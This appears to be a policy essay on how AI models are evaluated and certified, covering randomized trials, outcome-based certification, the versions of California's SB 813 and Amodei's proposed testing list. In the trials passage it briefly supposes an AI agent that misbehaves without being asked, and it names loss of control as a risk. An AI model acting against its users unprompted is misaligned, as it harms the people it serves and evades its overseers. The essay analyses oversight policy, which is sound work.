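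According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. For a harm this severe, it seems right to act without proof of danger and to expect companies to show that their models are safe. For a milder harm, the same rule might block useful products for little benefit.

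The stand-in task in a trial may be easier or harder than the real one, and results for novices may not apply to trained scientists. A better model may come out before a long trial ends. A trial of people using an AI assistant also can't detect an agent that misbehaves without being asked to.

Randomized experiments can measure some harms that red-teamers tend to miss. For example, researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot in different ways for several weeks and then ask how lonely or dependent they feel.

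### Certifying AI by its outcomes

Some proposals would build outcomes into the rules for AI, but "outcome" can mean different things. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon et al., 2024) sensibly advises NIST to specify the outcomes an evaluation should cover and leave the methods open, because rigid methods soon become obsolete. However, its example of an outcome is a result on a benchmark about developing or obtaining weapons of mass destruction. That result measures capability, and a regulator could require it without checking whether anyone had been harmed.

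California considered a bill that came closer to judging AI certifiers by real harm. Under the March 2025 version, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have written its own plan for risks such as hacking, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion and autonomous models, and the Attorney General couldn't have changed that plan. But the Attorney General could have revoked a body's designation if a model it certified caused significant harm.

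This was a clever use of outcomes, because a certifier that could lose its business over an unlisted harm would have a strong reason to look beyond the list.

The bill's weakness was that certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage, except for claims of intentional misconduct. The committee objected that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses they didn't cause. The threat of dismissal might also have had little effect on certifiers. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier, thought only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify, and an Attorney General with so few to choose from would hesitate to dismiss one.

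Legislators first weakened the defence and later removed it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, includes one that presumed the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. By June 2026, the bill had an "advanced safety standard" that relied on outcomes more vaguely. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9.

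| Version | Role of outcomes | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A certifier could lose its status if a model it had certified caused significant harm | Certification was a defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| June 2026 | To meet the advanced standard, a system had to achieve "demonstrable outcomes" that promote safety | Failing a standard would not by itself create liability |
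| Signed in September 2026 | The phrase is gone | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The law gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire a verifier. Newsom signed AB 1405 the same week, creating a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

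Legislators were right to drop the legal defence, because a certificate based on tests can't show that a model is safe enough to excuse its developer in advance. But the law no longer requires verifiers to consider outcomes. A verifier could propose to measure only how much of its own list it had covered, leaving the agency to object.

In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something closer to a required list. He called for compulsory outside testing of large models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The authorities would block or reverse the release of models that failed. The EU's Code also requires coverage of four risks, but it includes manipulation instead of automated research. Knowledgeable people drew up both lists, so the difference suggests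 that even a short list involves considerable judgement.

Amodei wants regulators to treat AI models like aircraft, and aviation authorities use both coverage and outcomes. In the United States, the most critical flight software has to meet a strict standard of test coverage, and investigators also study crashes. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, then grounded it in 2019 after two crashes. AI has no comparable system yet, partly because people haven't agreed on what should count as the equivalent of a crash.

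Whichever measure a law adopts, someone still has to decide which harms it applies to. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns about neglected harms and gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and an employer could meet every requirement without job applicants noticing a difference.

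California could still repeat this mistake. The agency must convene working groups to help develop its criteria, and the law reserves places for engineers from competing AI companies and for AI safety experts. The agency must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate". It could also invite others, starting with rejected job applicants and the parents of teenagers who use companion chatbots. These people would probably think of harms that the engineers leave out.
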